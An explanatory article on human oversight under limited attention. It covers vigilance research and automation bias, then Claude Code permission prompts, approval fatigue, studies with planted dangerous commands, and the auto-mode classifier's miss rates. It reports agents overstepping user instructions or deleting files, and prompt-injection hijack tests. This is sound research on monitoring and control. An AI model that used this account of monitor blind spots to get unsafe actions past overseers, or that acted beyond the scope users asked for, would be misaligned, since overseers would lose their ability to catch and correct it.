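# Designing oversight for human overseers with limited attention, time and energy

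## What limits a person who supervises a machine

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person, the overseer, monitors what the system does and can stop it, correct it or refuse what it proposes. Control-room operators oversee power stations, air traffic controllers oversee software that sequences aircraft, and programmers oversee AI agents that write and run code. Companies and lawmakers add an overseer because machines make mistakes that a person might catch, and because they want someone to answer for the outcome. How many mistakes the overseer catches depends partly on the machine, and partly on how much a person can watch and check in an hour and how long they can keep it up. Most of what researchers know about these limits comes from psychology and from human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together.

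An oversight protocol is the set of rules for what an overseer sees and when, what they must check, and what they may do about it. A bank, for example, might require a clerk to read every transfer above 10,000 euros before the money leaves, compare the account number with the customer's file, and telephone the customer if the two differ. The bank can change this protocol in several ways. It can raise the threshold so that the clerk has fewer transfers to read, allow more or less time for each one, or add or drop a step, such as the telephone call. It can change the information shown, perhaps by putting the customer's file on the same screen as the transfer. It can move the check to the end of the day, when the clerk is less busy but the money has already left. It can also decide whether the clerk may block a transfer or only report it to a manager.

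These choices affect one another. An extra step makes every check take longer, a better screen may make it quicker, and even a very attentive clerk can't protect the money if she sees the transfer only after it has gone through.

### Enough time to check

The simplest limit is arithmetic. Write *n* for the number of items that arrive in an hour, *t* for the time that a proper check of one item takes, and *T* for the time that the overseer has for checking in that hour. The protocol can work only if

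*n* × *t* < *T*

The capacity condition is that an overseer has enough time to check every request properly. Suppose a hypothetical software agent sends its overseer 60 requests an hour and a proper check takes 90 seconds. That makes 90 minutes of work every hour. An overseer who does proper checks clears only 40 requests an hour, so 160 are waiting after an eight-hour shift, which is another four hours of work. To keep up, the overseer would have to cut each check to 60 seconds, or to 30 seconds if other duties take up half of each hour.

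Hurried checks don't show up in the queue the way a backlog does, because every request still gets an answer with a name beside it. With coding agents, this decline in real scrutiny under a stream of mostly harmless requests is called approval fatigue.

Workload is the share of an overseer's time and mental capacity that the task demands. The ratio *n* × *t* ÷ *T* measures the time part and is 1.5 in the invented case. Queues form even when the ratio is just under 1, because requests arrive in clumps, and the problem is worse when one person supervises several machines. The value of *t* can also change, since a tired overseer may need longer for the same check. The capacity condition is therefore necessary for good oversight but far from sufficient, because a person with plenty of time can still miss what they are looking for.

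### Rare faults and false alarms

An overseer's miss rate is the share of bad items they let through, and their false alarm rate is the share of good items they stop. These are shares of different totals, so when bad items are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most of the items the overseer stops are good.

In a hypothetical stream of 10,000 items, 10 are bad. An overseer who catches 80% of the bad items and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones makes 8 justified stops and about 500 unjustified ones (5% of 9,990), so fewer than 2 stops in 100 are justified. If each stop takes ten minutes to resolve, the 508 stops take about 85 hours, and someone must have the capacity for that work too. Overall accuracy is misleading here because someone who approved everything without reading it would score 99.9%, while this overseer scores about 95%.

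Network-security software turns unusual traffic into alerts, which analysts sift through. Most of these alerts are false positives, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*.

Psychologists analyse the two kinds of error with signal detection theory, which treats each item as giving the observer some amount of evidence of a fault. Bad items give more evidence on average than good ones, but the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the peaks of the curves in units of their standard deviation. The criterion is the amount of evidence that the observer requires before reporting a fault. If *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then

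*d′* = *z*(share of bad items caught) − *z*(false alarm rate)

For the overseer in the example, *d′* is about 2.5. Suppose colleagues complain about the 500 wrongful stops, and the overseer demands more evidence before stopping an item, until the false alarm rate falls to 1%. Wrongful stops fall to about 100. But the overseer's eyesight and skill haven't changed, so *d′* stays the same and the share of bad items caught falls from 80% to about 56%. Four or five of the ten bad items now get through instead of two.

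### Watching for something that seldom happens

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for the small blips of German U-boats. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, recounts that they missed more blips the longer they watched, even though they were thoroughly trained and had every reason to try. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why, and the experiments that followed founded this field. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that he understood vigilance as a "psychological readiness to perceive and respond".

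Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test that Mackworth built. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, and the participant had to report each skip. Participants watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

The National Research Council reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour of a two-hour task, then declined more slowly until the end. A half-hour break fully restored performance. In another condition, participants also waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting made them worse overall, but detection rose sharply once the message came. Another group received a warning that an aircraft on a second display would enter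 a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then, but the warning made no difference. The interruption seems to have helped, whereas knowing that a moment was important did not. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, reports that feedback on performance also reduced the decline.

People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Researchers have found it in many kinds of tasks. They usually estimate that the decline is complete within 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

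The size of the decline in detection during a watch is less certain than its fame suggests. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared the results of 37 studies of simple visual signals and complained that the decline was "more presumed than established". Most experimenters had given people little practice. Few had measured how well the same people could see the signal before the watch began, and many averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the fastest part of the change. For stationary signals, Teichner found a small loss that was essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, and he attributed the difference to tired eyes.

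Other conditions matter as much as time on task. Detection gets worse when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of real signals stays the same, so a protocol that shows its overseer more harmless items per minute takes up more time and also makes real problems harder to detect. Studies of complex tasks have had mixed results. One experimenter had people watch three displays at once and saw performance decline from the first signal. Others used between 6 and 36 sources over several hours and found little or no decline, though people missed plenty of signals throughout. There is some evidence that training helps. In one experiment, people who had practised a detection task for several hundred trials, until it became automatic, maintained their performance through the session.

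The decline in vigilance seen in laboratory tasks may also occur in professionals at work. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) first recorded students' brain waves during a reaction-time task and identified patterns that accompanied falling vigilance. They then recorded professional air traffic controllers in 45-minute simulations built from real Munich traffic, one of which was almost fully automated. The students' patterns distinguished higher from lower vigilance in the controllers with up to 84% accuracy. However, the analysis rests on ten people, and a brain-wave pattern does not show that a controller missed an aircraft.

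Researchers have long disagreed about why observers report fewer targets over time. The observers may have lost sensitivity, adopted a stricter criterion, or stopped attending for a while. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the effect to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, using a different clock task, found a fall in sensitivity (*d′*). By 1977 the balance of evidence favoured the stricter criterion. In 1995, however, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the large majority of conditions.

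Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that much of this loss could be an artefact. In an easy task, people make almost no false alarms. If they become stricter about reporting a target, their hit rate drops but their false alarm rate has no room to fall, so *d′* decreases even though sensitivity hasn't changed. Thomson and colleagues had participants look for words naming four-legged creatures, and for one group they mixed in other animals as lures, which drew more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets with responses to the lures, they still found a stricter criterion but no loss of sensitivity. Critics replied that they had overlooked large parts of the literature. A newer method, which fits curves to responses at different signal strengths, gave evidence for all three mechanisms in one data set and for lapses of attention instead of lost sensitivity in another. *The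 vigilance decrement* concludes that some measured losses are artefacts, but that rejecting sensitivity loss altogether goes too far.

The dispute matters to protocol designers because the remedy depends on the cause. Breaks should help if the overseer's attention lapses, and a clearer display should help if the overseer can no longer tell good from bad. If the overseer's criterion for reporting a fault has gradually risen, the natural remedy is to remind them what a fault looks like and how often to expect one.

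Expectation matters because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In 1969, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger than the rest. They varied the share of rows with a larger disc from 2% to 36%. As targets became rarer, people caught a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms, as would happen if they applied a stricter criterion for reporting a target. The vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues later studied the effect in visual searches like those done by airport baggage screeners, and their work is much of the reason it is well known today.

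One explanation for the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over a watch, is that people start out expecting more targets than there are and report fewer as they learn the true rate. A. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this idea. If it is right, part of the decrement is sensible learning, but it makes overseers least willing to report faults in systems where faults are rare. The initial expectation also lasts, so people who train with frequent signals do better in later sessions than people who train with rare ones, whatever the rate in those sessions. This is one reason to use planted test items, which are known faults inserted into the work to measure whether the overseer catches them.

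### Relying on a machine that is usually right

In Mackworth's test the observer did all the detecting, whereas an overseer of automation watches a machine that already does the job well nearly all the time. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It produces errors of omission, where the machine raises no alarm and the person does nothing, and errors of commission, where the person follows a wrong instruction. Many researchers instead use the term complacency, meaning that people monitor the machine less than they should.

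Raja Parasuraman and colleagues supplied the first experimental evidence in 1993, in a study summarised by Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017). Non-pilots worked on a flight simulation with three tasks: keeping a marker on target, managing fuel, and watching the engine instruments for malfunctions. They detected over 70% of the malfunctions when they watched the instruments themselves. In the main condition, automation watched the instruments while participants did the other two tasks by hand and had to catch any malfunctions the automation missed. Detection fell substantially in this condition, but it did not fall when supervising the automation was their only task.

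This last result complicates the idea that supervisors are lazy, because the loss appeared when other work competed for attention and people shifted it to the manual work. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) report in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that the loss was worst when the automation had been both highly and constantly reliable. They also relay the argument that such a shift may be rational. The argument has force because some systems fail only about once in ten million hours of use. Somebody who supervised one for 2,000 hours a year over 40 years would have less than a 1% chance of ever seeing a failure. But the same shift can be ruinous on the day the system fails. Moving the display may not solve the problem, because two teams placed the automated task in the centre of the screen and people still missed its failures.

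A supervisor with spare capacity does not necessarily use it to supervise better. Casner and Schooler had pilots fly an approach in a simulator and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. When more of the flying was automated and the pilots had nothing to do, their thoughts tended to drift to unrelated matters instead of the flight ahead.

An overseer whose attention has drifted loses situation awareness, which is knowing what a system is doing, what that means, and what it is likely to do next. The engineer Mica Endsley calls these levels perception, comprehension and projection, and a failure at one level impairs the next. An Eastern Airlines L-1011 crashed after a failure of perception. Its crew concentrated on a warning light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. The crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France followed a failure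 of comprehension. The pilots could see the number they had set for the descent but did not realize it was in the wrong units. The display showed the number without the unit, which appeared only on the selection button, and the aircraft descended far more steeply than they intended.

Lisanne Bainbridge drew the general lesson in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, and the operator keeps what is left. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) quotes a passage in which she names two kinds of task that remain, monitoring the machine and taking over from it. People do both badly. When they monitor for rare faults, they have the problems that Mackworth found. Taking over requires manual skill and an up-to-date picture of the situation, and the operator loses both while the machine runs by itself.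 Operators also tend to have to take over when something has happened that the designers did not foresee, so it is likely to be the hardest moment of the shift. Bainbridge sees a further irony in expecting the operator to judge whether the machine is controlling the process well, when the designers replaced the operator because the machine controls it better.

### Overload, underload and impairment

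"Fatigue" covers several conditions with different causes, and a remedy for one can aggravate another. Chong and Baldwin (2021) distinguish three kinds in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*. Passive fatigue comes from too little stimulation, as when a driver monitors a car that steers itself. Active fatigue comes from sustained mental effort, and sleep-related fatigue comes from lost sleep and the time of day. Giving an overseer more items per hour, for example, might relieve passive fatigue but will worsen active fatigue.

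Researchers disagree about what causes these types of fatigue. Some think watching is monotonous and lets the mind wander, while others think it is hard work that uses up mental resources. Chong and Baldwin think each theory may be right about a different kind of fatigue, but they question the term "resources", which nobody has managed to define. The brain uses almost as much energy at rest as during a demanding task, so a tired observer is unlikely to have run out of energy. They hypothesize that connections between nerve cells strengthen during effortful waking hours and need sleep to return to balance.

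The psychomotor vigilance task is a good measure of the effects of sleep loss. A person presses a button as soon as a timer appears on a screen, and researchers count the lapses, usually reactions of half a second or more. Both partial and total sleep loss have moderate-to-large effects on the results, even when the test lasts only three minutes. By convention, that means a difference of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations, or more. The test requires no judgement, so its results show that sleep loss impairs the ability to notice and react, which is a basic part of checking.

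Besides detecting problems, the overseer has to remember which steps are done and which remain, and judge what a finding means. Most experiments on watchkeeping count detections, so there is less evidence on memory and judgement, and any ranking of which fails first is rough. Underload seems to impair detection first, because the mind wanders, and then memory for routine steps. Pilots whose minds had wandered forgot to make reports they had been instructed to make. Overload affects memory early. Air traffic controllers who monitored passively recalled less about the traffic as its volume grew, and took longer to answer questions about it. When time is also short, judgement suffers, because weighing a doubtful case is the slowest part of a check and the easiest to skip.

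Acute stress and intoxication can impair even a person who is well rested and has a reasonable number of items to check. Human factors researchers commonly hold that acute stress narrows attention to whatever seems most urgent, so people lose their place in a procedure and skip steps they know well. Alcohol makes vigilance decline faster and impairs judgement, including people's judgement of whether they are fit to work. A protocol that relies on overseers to report their own impairment therefore depends on judgement that may already be impaired.

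## Approving a coding agent's commands one by one

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system. A shell command might run the project's tests, delete a folder or send a file to an outside server. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally stopped before every file change and shell command, and went ahead only if the programmer approved.

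Approving commands one by one lets the overseer see each action before it happens and refuse it, but it produces a great many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of security decisions at dozens or hundreds a day, often in the middle of other work. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed volunteers as they judged an agent's requests. The median decision took about 16 seconds with a bare prompt and about 33 seconds with a display that explained what the action would do. At 200 prompts a day, that comes to 54 minutes of checking with the bare prompt and nearly two hours with the fuller display.

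The bare prompt is quicker partly because it shows only the command, which often reveals little about its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a routine command that deletes old build files and recompiles the program. Depending on a settings file in the project, it may remove only files that the computer can regenerate, or it may remove the source code and its entire history. The programmer sees the same command in both cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for an informed choice (some reports involved both).

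### What users did with the prompts

Users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026. In August 2026, the company put the figure at 97%. It attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention on its own. Most of an agent's commands are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive overseer would approve most of them. If 1 command in 100 deserved refusal, the right approval rate would be 99%, and someone who approved 97% would be refusing too many. The rise from 93% to 97% also does not show that attention got worse, because Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either figure.

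Anthropic compares individual permission requests with plans, which Claude Code can present for the user to accept. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. However, a plan contains much more to disagree with than a command to run the tests, and users can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. The comparison suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show how many dangerous commands they approve.

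Many Claude Code users have chosen settings that let the agent run some commands without asking them. They can write allow-rules, which approve a type of command in advance. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% allowed any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python. (It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or of those with rules.) An interpreter runs whatever program it is given, so an agent that can start Python without approval can do almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

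Programmers report similar habits in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received, so these requests may get the least scrutiny where agents do the most.

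Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reported, the sample does not represent developers in general, and people who take risks may hear about more incidents. Still, the result gives little reason to think that warnings would make programmers read the prompts.

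Tired or hurried approvals can also do lasting damage, because several coding tools let users extend a single approval to the rest of a session or longer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than greater trust in the agent. A tool that treats repeated approval as a preference could therefore grant lasting permission based on a lapse of attention.

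### One dangerous command in each session

To measure how many dangerous commands people let through, Anthropic planted some in a study it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran, because only the text on the screen had changed.

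The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the commands to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier alone stopped 800 commands, and the testers alone stopped 6. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
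| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Suppose a company used both checks, so that a person judged whatever the classifier let through. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or about 5%. Adding the person would therefore raise the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands the classifier missed were evidently harder for people too, and a second check is most useful when it misses different items from the first.

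This calculation assumes that people would be as careful with a classifier as they were without one. They would have little reason to be more careful, since the classifier lets nearly all harmless commands through and they would see almost as many prompts as before. They might be less careful if they assumed that the classifier had already caught anything serious. Earlier studies of automation found this kind of complacency.

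Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This resembles the vigilance decrement. The prevalence effect would also lower the refusal rate, because people who have seen 50 harmless prompts come to expect another harmless one. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the position of the swapped prompt. Some testers may also have reached 50 prompts because they clicked through them quickly, in which case part of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than time spent working.

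The initial 17% seems to matter more for protocol design than the later decline. Testers who had just started still approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure. If a break only made a tired tester as careful as a fresh one, most dangerous commands would still get through.

The 13.6% rate may not hold for programmers in general. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used it to justify a change to that product. The testers had no project of their own at stake, and anyone who assumed the test environment was disposable had little reason to refuse a destructive command. Programmers working on their own code might be more careful, although they also have deadlines. Anthropic does not say how it chose the commands, and a set that closely matched the classifier's own rules would make the classifier look better than it is. It also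 does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so readers cannot tell whether the testers failed to recognise the danger or needed a lot of evidence before refusing anything.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode. Programmers who work on live databases may be more likely to keep manual approval, and serious accidents would be more common in their sessions under either system. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they could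 differ because the safety systems flagged more minor problems in one mode than in the other.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

### How much a better prompt would help

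People do considerably better in some other experiments, partly because the set-ups differ. Hossain and colleagues studied requests that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file, and several steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the final request shows that it breaks the user's instruction.

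Eighty unpaid volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. Those who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43.3% when the display showed the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instruction and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth display contained the same facts as the log but connected them in a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from the full invoice records. People who used it approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests.

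Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it brought a further gain of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this may be due to chance, since the interval ran from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. The improvement also had drawbacks. People took about twice as long as with the short description, found the work more demanding, and approved slightly fewer harmless requests (85.8% instead of 91.7%).

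Even with the short description, these volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers stopped. The two figures are not directly comparable because the requests were different. The volunteers also had three advantages over a programmer who gets 200 prompts a day, nearly all of them harmless. They had only 12 decisions to make, reviewing was their whole task, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe.

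*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action, another relied on automated review by a model, and a third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

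The rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than approving each action did, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Human approval was therefore about 5.6 points ahead of automated review, a gap so small that it may be chance. People roughly matched the automated reviewer here, but they had to stay alert for only 18 actions, and the reviewer was not Anthropic's classifier.

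People who wrote rules in advance chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They put off deciding what they would never allow, although making that decision once, calmly, is how such rules should save attention. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but the total time was not reliably lower once Yan included the time spent setting up the rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, people had approved 133 when asked. Claude Code's users often did the opposite and wrote rules that allowed almost everything. Neither habit produces rules that cover the easy cases and leave a few hard ones for the person to decide.

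### Handing the decision to a classifier

Anthropic's answer was auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with triage. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once. So do edits to files inside the project, because programmers can review and undo them later. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier.

As Anthropic describes it, the classifier works in two steps. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons step by step before it decides. Both steps use only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot sway the result, and the contents of files and web pages, which may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. When the classifier blocks an action,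 the agent receives the reason and usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5%, and the second step reduced it to 0.4%. Together, the two steps wrongly stop about 40 of every 10,000 harmless actions, compared with 850 for the filter alone. After most of these stops, the agent tries again without taking any of the programmer's time, so the programmer has almost no approval work left.

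Adding the second step reduced false alarms but increased misses. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the fast filter to 17% with both steps. On these figures, *d′* rises from about 2.9 to about 3.6. It would have stayed the same if the second step had only raised the amount of evidence needed to block an action, so the slower check also seems to be better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. But 17% of 52 cases is only nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

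The 52 cases can't show whether the classifier is better than a person. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so mistakes that people noticed are overrepresented. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who approved every action carefully, and that it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

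In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows what they meant, and a short question about the intended scope would reveal this better than a request to approve a line of code.

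Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear aim but unclear limits, such as a request to cancel an old job when several jobs had similar names. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions that followed. Some of these were of a type that auto mode never sends to the classifier. Among the actions the classifier examined, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their figures are not comparable with the 17%, because their tests deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They ran the tests in April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Their results suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly users say what they want.

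Wu, Chen and colleagues tested auto mode on SABER, an existing benchmark of programming requests that can do harm if an agent carries them out naively. Under auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without any checks. The rate fell to 6.7% with their own system, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the project, with the network disconnected, and judges what the command actually did. But they were testing a rival to auto mode, and they used other companies' models in place of Anthropic's agent and classifier, so the results are weak evidence about Anthropic's product. They do suggest that automated checkers, like the volunteers in the invoice experiment, judge better when they can see consequences.

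Anthropic commissioned outside tests too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, whose miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions, and none succeeded with auto mode on. But the average success rate against the same group of models was only 0.09% with the permission checks off, so nearly all of this resistance came from the models themselves.

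Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans on 14 August 2026. By mid-November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A programmer asked to do such a review, or to respond to a prompt after repeated blocks, may now have gone hours without watching the agent. These requests are more likely to deserve refusal than the earlier ones, which should help. But the programmer must first work out what the agent has been doing, which is the problem of taking over that Bainbridge described.

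### Supporting the person who still has to decide

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that developers should design for the overseer's limits as seriously as for the agent's abilities. In their view, people who rely on agents get less practice at doing the work and judging it, so they become worse at oversight the longer they do it. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make careful review even rarer.

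They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the person must follow and authorise as they happen. To the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, they reply that these are necessary, but that explanations can be wrong, people seldom read them closely, and no interface can fix a working day that is too long.

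This position paper does not test its proposals on coding agents. It has more in common with Anthropic's approach than its title suggests, since it recommends automatic checks and firm limits on what an agent may do without approval, so that human attention goes where it is needed. They differ mainly on what to do for the person afterwards.

One proposal is to have overseers commit to a view before they see the machine's answer. A programmer might have to write down which folders a clean-up should touch before seeing the agent's command. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested the idea with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants replaced ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes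 wrong. In some conditions the suggestion and an explanation appeared straight away, while in others people had to decide for themselves first, ask for the suggestion, or wait for it.

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, meaning that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when the suggestion and explanation appeared at once. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was also greater, on average, for people who enjoy effortful thinking. This is a problem for a commercial tool, because the users who most need the extra step may benefit least from it. Many Claude Code users switched off a check they found annoying. A forcing step also makes every check longer, which would be impractical at 200 prompts a day but may be tolerable for the two or three decisions that remain after automatic triage.

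Mitchell and colleagues also recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. This interrupts the overseer less and shows how the actions fit together, which separate prompts hide. The survey of 203 developers offers some indirect support, since those who inspected lists of changes were less likely to approve several of the riskier types of action without careful checking. However, batch review works only for actions that someone can undo. The overseer can restore a deleted file from a saved copy, but can't make a leaked password secret again. Anthropic's exemption for edits inside the project follows the same reasoning, though the programmer still has to review the finished code separately.

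Other proposals are breaks, rotation between tasks, and shared shifts. Research on vigilance supports these measures for people who watch for long periods, and they should help someone whose attention has faded. They would help Anthropic's testers less, since most of them approved the dangerous command even when they had only just begun.

An organisation can't tell which of these methods work unless it measures what its overseers catch. Real faults occur too rarely to measure this with, and approval rates are weak evidence of it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose planting test items, which they call canaries, and giving overseers who miss them a break, a change of task or more training. They also suggest tracking whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to rate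 employees, and that people may start aiming for good scores rather than careful review.

Airport security has used planted test items for decades. In threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which threats are artificial and must respond to all of them. If the screener reports the fake one, the software displays a message that it was a test, and the screener checks the bag again for real threats. If the screener misses it, the software displays a message about the miss. Supervisors learn what share of the fake threats each screener finds, which they could never learn from real bombs. The practice also gives screeners feedback and shows them threats more often, and both tend to improve detection in laboratory tasks.

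Anthropic's experiment used essentially the same method once per session, and it shows that a company can plant a dangerous command safely by changing only the text of the prompt. Using the method routinely would be harder. If a programmer met 20 planted commands in a month and caught half of them, the measured rate would be 50%, give or take about 22 percentage points, so a company could spot a serious problem but not a modest decline. The planted commands also have to resemble the faults that matter. Unlike a gun, which is forbidden in any passenger's cabin bag, a deletion command can be right or disastrous depending on the project. An obviously destructive command tests whether a programmer is reading at all. To test the judgement that the classifier most often gets wrong, somebody would have to write a command that fits the task but goes slightly beyond what the user had asked for.

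## Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Long before coding agents existed, hospitals had trouble with people clicking past warnings. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software compares the order with the patient's record and shows an alert if it finds a possible problem. This reverses the roles in a permission prompt, since the doctor proposes the action and the software checks it, but the doctor still has to decide many times a day whether a warning matters.

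An allergy alert appears when the patient's record lists a reaction to the drug or a related drug, and a dose alert appears when the dose is outside the usual range. An interaction alert appears when the new drug could react badly with one that the patient already takes. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* describes the usual message, which explains the interaction and its possible effects and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug. Ten drugs make 45 pairs that could interact, and twenty make 190. The rules behind these alerts tend to use little information about the patient, so they produce many false alarms.

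### Which overrides are mistakes

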